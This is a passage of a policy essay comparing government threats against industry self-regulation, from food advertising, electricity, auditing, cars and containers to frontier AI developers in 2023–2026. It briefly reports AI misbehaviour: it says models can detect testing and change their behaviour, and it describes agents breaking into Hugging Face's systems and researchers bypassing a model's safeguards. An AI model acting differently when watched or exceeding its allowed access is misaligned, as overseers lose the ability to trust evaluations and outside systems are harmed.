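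FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) presented this as an expansion, but BBB National Programs' *Companies Agree to Revisions to Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Core* (2026) says the pledge already applied to those media. Members also restated a commitment to use digital tools to keep such advertisements away from children. On the first of the five questions, the revisions are mostly new wording for existing duties. If a coder counts the strategy as a threat, the case is pending until 2028, and the change so far is symbolic.

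### Britain puts limits into law

The British codes had the same coverage problem as the American pledge. They restricted advertising for less healthy food based on the audience, so companies could still reach many children through programmes that whole families watched. A new law uses the time of day instead. Since 5 January 2026, it has banned advertisements for identifiable less healthy products on television and on-demand services between 5:30am and 9pm, and in paid online space at any time. This avoids the problem the FTC could not solve in 1978, but it also restricts what adults see.

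Parliament passed the underlying Act in April 2022, and the restrictions were meant to start in January 2023. The government postponed them first to October 2025 and then to January 2026 (Taylor Wessing, 2026). According to the law firm Wiggin, the last delay gave ministers time to add an explicit exemption for brand advertising. A company can therefore show its name or logo as long as viewers cannot identify a less healthy product. The law also exempts businesses with fewer than 250 employees and, as Lewis Silkin (2025) notes, does not cover radio, newspapers or posters.

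The Food Foundation's *'World leading' junk food advertising ban still allowing businesses to target children* blames corporate lobbying for weakening the policy. The charity wants a stricter ban, so its account needs checking. The delay and the exemption are documented, and both helped advertisers. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, describes exchanges between the government and the code committees over brand advertising. That fits the charity's account, but the government and the committees also needed to settle what the law covered. Lobbying probably affected the timing and the exemption, though it did not stop the law.

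Advertisers agreed with the government to follow the restrictions voluntarily from October 2025, and the Advertising Association's *AA Comment on Less Healthy Food Advertising Restrictions Take Legal Effect* reported strong compliance before Christmas. By then companies knew the rules and the starting date, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they respond to a threat that might never become law.

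The case is best coded as a threat carried out, because the government overrode the industry's code. But it did not replace the ASA. The code committees wrote the new limits into their codes, and the ASA enforces them, with Ofcom as the statutory backstop. This made the law much easier to implement than a takeover would have been, because ministers had to define less healthy food and set the restricted hours but did not need a new agency to judge individual advertisements.

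The ASA has used its new role, publishing six rulings in July 2026 that West (2026) reported in *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules*. In one of them, the ASA decided that an M&M's brand character had broken the restrictions (Bhowmik, 2026, *M&M’s character infringes UK food advert rules*). The brand exemption therefore has limits, at least when a character is closely tied to a product.

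Early signs of a change in behaviour are mixed. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reported that an advertising technology company had found far fewer identifiable less healthy products in this year's Christmas advertisements. But Retail Gazette's *Junk food chains getting around advert rules by using social media* (2026) reported that in June the charity Bite Back accused the largest fast-food chains of using social media to get round the rules. Showing fewer of these products in advertisements may make little difference if children still see a restaurant's logo or see the food elsewhere.

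The definition of "less healthy" matters too, because the law still relies on a nutrition model from 2004–05. *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026), by the campaign group Obesity Health Alliance, examined the advertisements shown during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*. It found seven identifiable products, including burgers and crisps, that passed the old model. It estimated that six of them would fail an updated version, which the government published in January 2026 but has not yet applied to the restrictions. One evening's television is a very small sample, but it shows how an advertiser can comply with the law while promoting burgers to a family audience.

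The UK government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets (*Landmark junk food ad ban to protect kids' health*). Spread across roughly 14 million under-18s, that is about 500 calories per child per year, or less than two a day. Even if the estimate is right, an effect this small will be hard to detect in children's weight. Researchers would do better to start by counting the advertisements children see, including posters and unpaid social media posts, to tell whether advertising has fallen or just moved to other media.

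## When the threat is carried out or backfires

Britain put limits on food advertising into law but left the ASA to enforce them. Governments also took over from voluntary arrangements in American electricity, American auditing and the European car industry. In each case they legislated between seven and twenty-five years after the first serious proposal or threat, and they kept more of the old arrangement than one might expect. A list of successful threats would omit these cases, along with European freight containers, where a threat helped to wreck a standard and the rules ended up looser than before.

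### Electricity: an industry that asked for a law

After a blackout hit the north-eastern United States in 1965, utilities set up a council to agree on rules for keeping the grid stable. The council is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, write that compliance with its rules relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Each utility had reason to want its neighbours to be careful, because a failure on one part of the grid can spread.

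Competition weakened that system in the 1990s by turning cooperating utilities into rivals. In December 1997 NERC's expert panel recommended mandatory rules under federal oversight. NERC then worked with the industry and the Department of Energy on a draft law, which its board approved on 1 February 1999. Legislators put the text into several bills, but Congress passed none of them.

Nobody was threatening NERC, since it wanted the law. The case therefore doesn't belong in the success rate for threats, but it shows how long a government can take to act even when the body concerned is asking it to.

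On 14 August 2003 another blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to it. A year later the bill was still stuck in the Senate because of a dispute over legal protection for makers of a fuel additive, according to Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout*. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005, using NERC's text almost word for word.

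The old body, NERC, survived nearly intact. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had mainly regulated energy markets, had to create a reliability office. In 2006 it gave the new legal role to NERC, "the only obvious candidate" according to Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*. NERC submitted 102 standards, most of which it had adopted as voluntary standards the year before, and FERC approved an initial 83. From June 2007, utilities that broke them could be fined up to $1 million a day. NERC's engineers kept drafting the rules, but FERC could now order changes.

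### Auditing: a concession that lasted 25 years

Auditors check that companies have followed FASB's rules. Their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), had written the rules for these audits since the 1930s. In 1977, after a large railway bankruptcy and a bribery scandal, Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the federal government should regulate the profession. The AICPA instead offered a self-regulatory programme, overseen by a new Public Oversight Board that the audit firms paid for.

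No law followed for 25 years. This looks like an unusually durable case of pre-emption by concession, although Congress might not have legislated anyway.

The collapse of Enron in late 2001 ended the arrangement. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chair, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private regulator. According to GAO (2002), Congress's audit office, the SEC had evidently developed the plan with the AICPA and the five largest firms, and the Public Oversight Board said nobody had consulted it. On 20 January the board voted unanimously to close. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher (2002), wrote to Pitt that the SEC's plan had no place for the board. In a second letter, he wrote that the board could not oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so". *Professional Issues* (2002), in the Journal of Accountancy, reported that shortly before closing, the board called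 for a successor created by federal law.

Pitt's plan would have kept the new regulator's funding private. Congress went further after WorldCom disclosed an even larger fraud in June, and the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. Goelzer noted in *The PCAOB and tax services* that Congress had resolved in a few weeks questions debated since the 1930s.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit organisation that the SEC supervises. The board could have let the AICPA keep writing the rules, as the AICPA lobbied it to do, but in April 2003 the board voted to write them itself. Goelzer, one of its first members, explained in the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* that the board did not want to appear to be ceding authority to the profession it regulated.

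The AICPA lost its authority within months, but the PCAOB had no rules of its own when it took over, so it adopted the AICPA's as interim standards. According to the PCAOB's *Interim Standards*, those it has not updated or replaced are still in force, substantially as adopted. They include the rules on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, which QC 1000 is due to replace on 15 December 2026, more than 23 years after the takeover.

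### Carmakers: a promise that postponed a law

In July 1998 the European carmakers' trade association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from 186.5 grams in 1995. ACEA does not write technical standards, so the case is mainly useful as a test of promises. Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, used the industry's archives to reconstruct how the European Commission obtained the promise.

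EU environment ministers wanted 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1997 ACEA offered the equivalent of 169 grams by 2005. The Commission dismissed this as "business as usual" and warned that if the talks failed, EU legislators would decide how much each company had to cut. Austria pressed for a deadline of March 1998. At a workshop in Strasbourg that February, the Commission described what a directive might contain, including penalties for cars that used too much fuel and even trade bans. It also named 140 grams as the weakest target it would accept. ACEA offered that figure 20 days later.

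The Commission had a clear demand, a date and at least an outline of a fallback. The carmakers most feared the European Parliament, which had been calling for 90 grams and which Renault considered "uncontrollable". The Commission's industry department also wanted a deal, partly to keep control of car policy, and had been willing to give up the 120-gram target from the start.

At first ACEA seemed to be keeping its promise. Its interim target for 2003 was 165–170 grams, and its average that year was 163.7. Over the next three years the average fell by only 2.9 grams. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) puts the 2008 average at 153.4 grams, so the carmakers had delivered about 70% of the promised cut.

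One weakness was that the target applied to the association as a whole, which created the free-rider problem from the bargaining models. Makers of small cars refused to go below 140 grams to compensate for makers of large ones, and ACEA did not report individual companies' results to the Commission. In 2009 Fiat's new cars averaged 130.1 grams and Daimler's 166.8, but Daimler had not broken any promise of its own.

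The threat still probably reduced emissions. ACEA's average in 2005 was 161.1 grams, about 8 grams lower than it had offered for that year before the Commission increased the pressure. The true effect may be smaller, because companies often make a weak first offer.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* followed in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with another 10 to come from other measures, such as biofuels. Each manufacturer, rather than ACEA, was now responsible for meeting a target, which was adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a premium if it exceeded that target. The law kept the fleet-wide averaging and the monitoring scheme from the voluntary period. Companies could still share the burden by pooling their results,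 but only openly.

The outcome counts as substantive change if the observation window closes at the 2008 deadline, because emissions fell considerably, and as "threat carried out" if the window extends into 2009. Both classifications are defensible, but the second makes it clearer that a law was still needed despite the promise. The law also came later and was weaker than ministers had wanted in 1996.

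### The container standard that fell apart

Most European freight travels on pallets, which fit badly into the standard international shipping container. In the mid-1990s, companies that combined road and rail transport began designing a better container in a CEN committee. They agreed on the basic design in May 1997. It would hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25, and operators could stack it and lift it from the top.

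In April 2003 the Commission proposed a directive to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies would not have had to use it. But the Commission also hinted at further laws to promote the standard and refused to say what they would contain (Meyer 2012, *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*). Rumours spread that it might offer tax incentives, give subsidies only to companies that used the design, or phase out other containers.

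Road hauliers and shipping and barge operators, which had stayed away from the committee, now joined it to change the design or stop it before it became compulsory. Barge operators complained that only three of the new containers would fit side by side on many vessels, instead of four. The committee lost its consensus, and CEN never called a vote.

Opponents also lobbied the EU institutions. The IRU (2004), which represents road hauliers, argued that the market should determine how companies moved freight. The Council dropped the proposal from its agenda after one round of discussions. Parliament supported it but narrowed the container to fit into ships, which meant it could no longer carry pallets as intended. The Commission reversed that change in 2004, but its transport department lost interest in the project after a reorganisation.

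In 2006 the Commission reinterpreted its size limits to allow 45-foot containers, which the shipping industry had long wanted. It withdrew the proposal in March 2008. Companies still used many incompatible containers and could now use larger ones too. The case counts as a backfire, though a strict coder would exclude it because the Commission never stated a consequence.

### Why did it backfire?

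Meyer argues that private standard-setting often depends on a small group whose members want similar things. Taking part is expensive and requires expertise, so companies with other interests tend to stay away. A threat gives them a reason to join. If officials need a new law to carry out the threat, opponents can also take the dispute to the legislature, where lobbying is cheaper and technical knowledge matters less. In a later version of the paper, Meyer (2013) calls this a change of venue.

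The order of events fits this explanation, and Meyer interviewed 18 people involved in container standards or familiar with the dispute. But the committee had agreed on its design in 1997 and still had no adopted standard six years later, so the work may already have been stuck. The effect of the threat is also hard to separate from that of the proposed directive that came with it. Even if the Commission had never hinted at anything more, the directive would have given the Council and Parliament a chance to block the standard.

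A single design may also have been unrealistic. In *The role of standardisation in European intermodal transportation*, Gharehgozli, de Vries and Decrauw (2019) concluded that maritime and continental transport require different standards. The combined-transport operators were the design's natural supporters, but even their association, UIRR, recalled backing the directive with "guarded criticism".

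The carmakers were just as divided, and the Commission's threat would have taken their dispute to Parliament too. French and German companies had spent months fighting over how to express the target. But they all expected a worse result from Parliament than from the Commission, so they settled within weeks. The hauliers and shipping companies, by contrast, had good reason to think they could do better in a political fight than in CEN's committee.

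Meyer's mechanism is therefore plausible, but it probably applies only when some of the companies expect to gain from a political fight. Officials can check this before they make a threat by asking who would lobby against the bill and whether those opponents could win. The container threat was vague, which probably made matters worse because each company could imagine the version that would hurt it most.

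### When to stop threatening and legislate

The table shows how long each takeover took.

| Case | First proposal or threat to law | Trigger to law | Law to first binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 7 years 8 months, from the panel's report | 2 years, from the blackout | 1 year 10 months |
| Auditing | 25 years, from the Metcalf hearings | 8 months, from Enron's collapse | Under 9 months |
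| Cars | 11 years, from the Strasbourg workshop | 2 years 2 months, from the Commission's announcement | Under 3 years |

Threatening NERC would have achieved little, because it had no power to enforce its rules. More than five years before the 2003 blackout, it had said in effect that it needed legal authority. Mandatory rules might not have prevented the blackout, but the investigators' findings suggest they would have made it less likely. When a body's own experts say that voluntary compliance is no longer enough, legislators have little to gain by waiting for compliance to improve.

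After 2003, ACEA needed to cut 4.7 grams a year to keep its promise of reaching 140 by 2008, but its largest annual cut since 2000 had been 2.6. The 2003 figures were public by June 2005, when IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported growing calls for action, especially from Berlin. Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* cited an anonymous Commission source who said colleagues commonly knew the target would be missed but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The Commission waited until 2007 to announce a law. If it had started in mid-2005 and moved at the same speed, the regulation would have passed before the promise expired.

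Officials can reasonably start drafting a regulation once meeting the deadline would require the industry to move much faster than it ever has. Waiting for the deadline would lose them years, and they can still withdraw the draft if the industry catches up.

An early draft is also useful because the chance to pass a law may come suddenly. NERC's text was six years old when Congress adopted it. Both American laws followed disasters, but because Congress acted in both cases, they cannot show how often a disaster leads to no law.

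Legislating early would not have saved the container standard, because the Commission's bill did not have enough support in the Council. An official in that position might do better to help the committee finish its work and avoid suggesting that the result will become compulsory.

### Does one takeover make the next threat more believable?

Halfteck's point about reputation suggests that carrying out one threat should make later threats more effective, but the evidence is mixed. In 2003 the EU adopted a directive to replace another voluntary agreement with the carmakers, on pedestrian safety. Yet the emission cuts by ACEA's members then slowed to 1.9 grams in 2004, 0.7 in 2005 and 0.3 in 2006.

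The carmakers then cut emissions by 7.4 grams in the two years after 2006, as the Commission prepared a law on those emissions. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving technology they introduced in 2008 partly to the coming regulation and partly to record oil prices and new car taxes. Even so, a specific bill seems to have affected the carmakers more than an example from another field.

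A reputation for carrying out threats can make a backfire worse. The Commission's transport department was known for imposing legislation, which is one reason companies took its vague hints about containers seriously. Such a reputation is also specific to one institution. Congress reorganised audit oversight in 2002, but FASB still resisted a House bill two years later because the SEC supported the board.

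After a takeover, officials may have enough control that they rarely need to threaten. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, and successive SEC chairs have replaced its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*). In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed its quality control standard, QC 1000, by a year, reportedly after the SEC's chair and chief accountant had urged it to (Ho 2025, *SEC Opens Comment Period on PCAOB's Delay of Quality Control Standard*). The SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% in January 2026 (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). In September the board, under new leadership, voted to relax the standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the changes in November (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone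 for the PCAOB'*).

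## What governments have threatened AI developers with, and what changed

No government controls the companies that build the most capable AI systems as closely as the SEC controls the audit board. Governments have mostly asked these companies for promises, although in June 2026 an order from the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same day.

AI developers also differ from the bodies in the earlier cases because they are rival firms, and no single organisation writes their rules. Nobody can change the safety policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one vote, the way FASB can change what every listed American company reports. The closest they have to a common body is the Frontier Model Forum. According to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit to encourage discussion and action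 on safety, after making their first promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information about risks, but it cannot stop them from releasing models or fine them for breaking promises.

Officials therefore have to persuade each company separately, and each has a reason to let its rivals accept the disadvantages of being cautious. But a company can change its policy on its own, so the research on firms is a better guide here.

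### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Congress was also holding hearings on AI, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places the companies' commitments after both events. Seven companies signed eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about dangers, to guard unreleased models against theft and to report publicly on what their models could do.

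In its July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised "an Executive Order" and "bipartisan legislation". Under the narrow definition this was not a threat, because the administration did not offer to drop either if the companies behaved well. Biden issued the order that autumn, with reporting requirements for systems more advanced than any that then existed. The companies had promised to keep their commitments only until regulations covered the same issues, so they apparently expected rules whatever they did.

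In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested whether the companies kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The 16 companies scored 54% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

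The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has, in effect, stolen the model. The average score was 17%, meaning the researchers found evidence for about 8 of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and several signatories mostly did not develop models. Elsewhere the scoring was generous, since a company could earn points for safety research or for supporting AI education, which many would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues note that the White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and they recommend that companies report what they changed as a result. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell which behaviour is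 new.

The July commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind its rivals could release a new model that they didn't cover. The White House fixed this in September by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

If a coder counts the episode as a threat, the best entry is "symbolic change", with another cause equally plausible. The commitments were not binding, and the evidence does not show that behaviour changed because of them. "Threat carried out" is also defensible because Biden issued his order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, well before the three-year window closed, while the commitments stayed in place.

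In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a more precise promise from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

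Publishing a document was easier than keeping the promise to stop, which is almost impossible to check from outside because a company sets its own threshold and usually runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among them. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but one of the reasons for this one is hard to rebut. Recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even an honest company may not know whether it has kept its promise. The two governments named no penalty in Seoul, so this episode does not count as a threat either.

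### A European code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models and respect copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice describing how to meet these requirements. The Commission could impose common rules instead if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the Commission's AI Office judged it inadequate.

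The experts missed the May deadline for the code but published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission accepted it on 1 August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission's power to impose common rules was part of the shadow of hierarchy, as was its power to adopt its own specifications if AI standards were late. But the power to impose common rules was a weak threat against any single company because the Commission could use it only if the whole code failed, so Meta could refuse to sign while other companies kept the code in place.

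The law itself gave companies a better reason to sign the code. Its duties applied from 2 August 2025 whether or not a company signed, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, but companies that refused have to show it another way. Coders should record substantive change if they count the episode, but attribute it to an existing law. The episode resembles the WHOIS case, in which ICANN changed its rules after fines had become possible.

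### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic got the bill amended and then concluded that it would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

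Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It drops the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements. Companies still decide what their frameworks contain, and can change them if they publish the new version with their reasons, but the law now requires them to follow the frameworks they publish.

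The companies' earlier promises made this law easier to write. Legislators did not have to decide how dangerous a model could be, because leading developers had already tried to answer that question in published documents. Congress had similarly adopted the electricity industry's own text, although NERC had asked for a law and most AI developers had not.

New York and Illinois followed. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped audits, among other requirements.

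The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, so C in the bargaining model would be tiny if it consisted only of the fine. The laws probably have more effect by forcing companies to disclose information about incidents that customers, journalists and claimants' lawyers can use.

Nobody offered to withdraw these bills if developers improved their behaviour, so a strict definition of a threat would exclude them. If they are included, California's two bills count as one case, because legislators repeated much of the first bill's demand in the second. The outcome of that case is "threat carried out", though in a weaker form.

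The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and raised the possibility of using federal grants to pressure the states, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The companies disagree about overriding state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt as a single national standard replacing state rules. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

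### A voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering stricter controls of its own. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested the government might vet new models before release "just like an FDA drug". He attached no demand to the suggestion, so it was not a threat under the narrow definition, but developers had reason to take it seriously.

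Some AI developers resisted successfully. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly derailed the plan. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that shortened the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The section on the framework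 included a disclaimer that it did not authorise a mandatory licence. But the disclaimer covered only that section, and another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June: Mythos 5, for a small group of cybersecurity partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June barring foreign nationals from both. The ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

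Officials were worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the comparison is specific enough for others to repeat.

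The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious security bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It said these promises partly continued nearly two years of testing with the government.

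The new classifier was a substantive change, and Anthropic's own account documents the cause, but it is less clear whether a threat produced it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If officials warned him what would follow, the government made a private threat and carried it out. A coder could instead treat the continuing ban as the threat, as with the EU's voting rules for ETSI, and record substantive change. A strict coder would exclude the case because the department was using an existing law and had stated no public condition in advance.

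Commerce's legal position was not obviously strong. The Harvard Law Review called export law "a strained fit" for the directive and noted that the department had rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on its control list. This hardly mattered in practice, because a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than 18 days, and Anthropic was losing access to its customers the whole time. A government does not need to be certain of winning in court when delay harms the developer this much.

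It is also unclear how much safety motivated the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, because officials had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model, and said it was hard to tell whether they were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The government restored access after Anthropic made a technical fix for the specific problem Amazon had found, which is some evidence that officials were worried about safety.

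### OpenAI limits a release

Less than two weeks after the ban, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

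OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described this as a short-term step, taken at the government's request, that should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch. After testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

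No official publicly mentioned a penalty, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The episode is therefore closer to the Family Hour case in American broadcasting than to a public threat. But the government had just taken a rival's product off the market. This supports Halfteck's point about reputation better than the earlier cases do, because the same administration acted twice within two weeks over the same kind of risk. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. It had strengthened its safeguards and worried that its tests might miss some ways of misusing the model.

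If a coder includes the case, it counts as a substantive but temporary change. OpenAI's statement documents that the government's request caused the change, but the threat behind that request is inferred.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of the government's role. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* come from different parts of the political spectrum, but both conclude that the voluntary system was compulsory in practice. They seem right about the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence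 is weaker for other developers because there is no comparable case of one refusing.

### A framework nobody outside can read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CNBC had already reported that officials were taking over decisions about who got early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves.

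More than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. According to 高, officials told them that models whose weights anyone can download would not face this round of testing. This exemption matters because a government cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were private. Five Democratic senators asked how officials assessed models and why they had restricted Anthropic's.

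The document was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, asked which models the document covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot yet tell what a company has agreed to do or whether it has done it. If the June order counts as a threat, the case is pending until June 2029.

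Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Just Security argued that the order fits a wider pattern in which the administration relies on broad discretion and alliances with private companies instead of ordinary rulemaking. Under such a system, a developer that wants to avoid trouble may gain more from staying on good terms with officials than from improving its safety tests.

### Another set of promises

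Around 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four parts as internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, staff with enough authority to enforce them, independent audits, and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

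The commitment answers one complaint about the 2023 promises, because an auditor might find out whether a company is keeping its word. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing these systems unanswered. People who want stricter rules worry instead that the promise will reduce demand for a law. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that it might, especially with so many of the leading companies taking part.

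Federal legislation was a weak threat at the time. Trump opposed it, and the House speaker said that changes in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The change is symbolic for now, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force. That might become a threat if officials say what would make them do it.

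Recent accidents are at least as good an explanation for the commitment. During tests that summer, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers had disclosed similar incidents. *The New York Times* reported on the day of the meeting that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in. If that is accurate, OpenAI ignored the warnings even though it had promised the White House in 2023 to test its models for dangerous hacking abilities and to invest in security.

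### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Officials have also used threats to press a developer to relax its limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it permitted all lawful uses by 27 February 2026. That label is intended for suppliers that might endanger national security.

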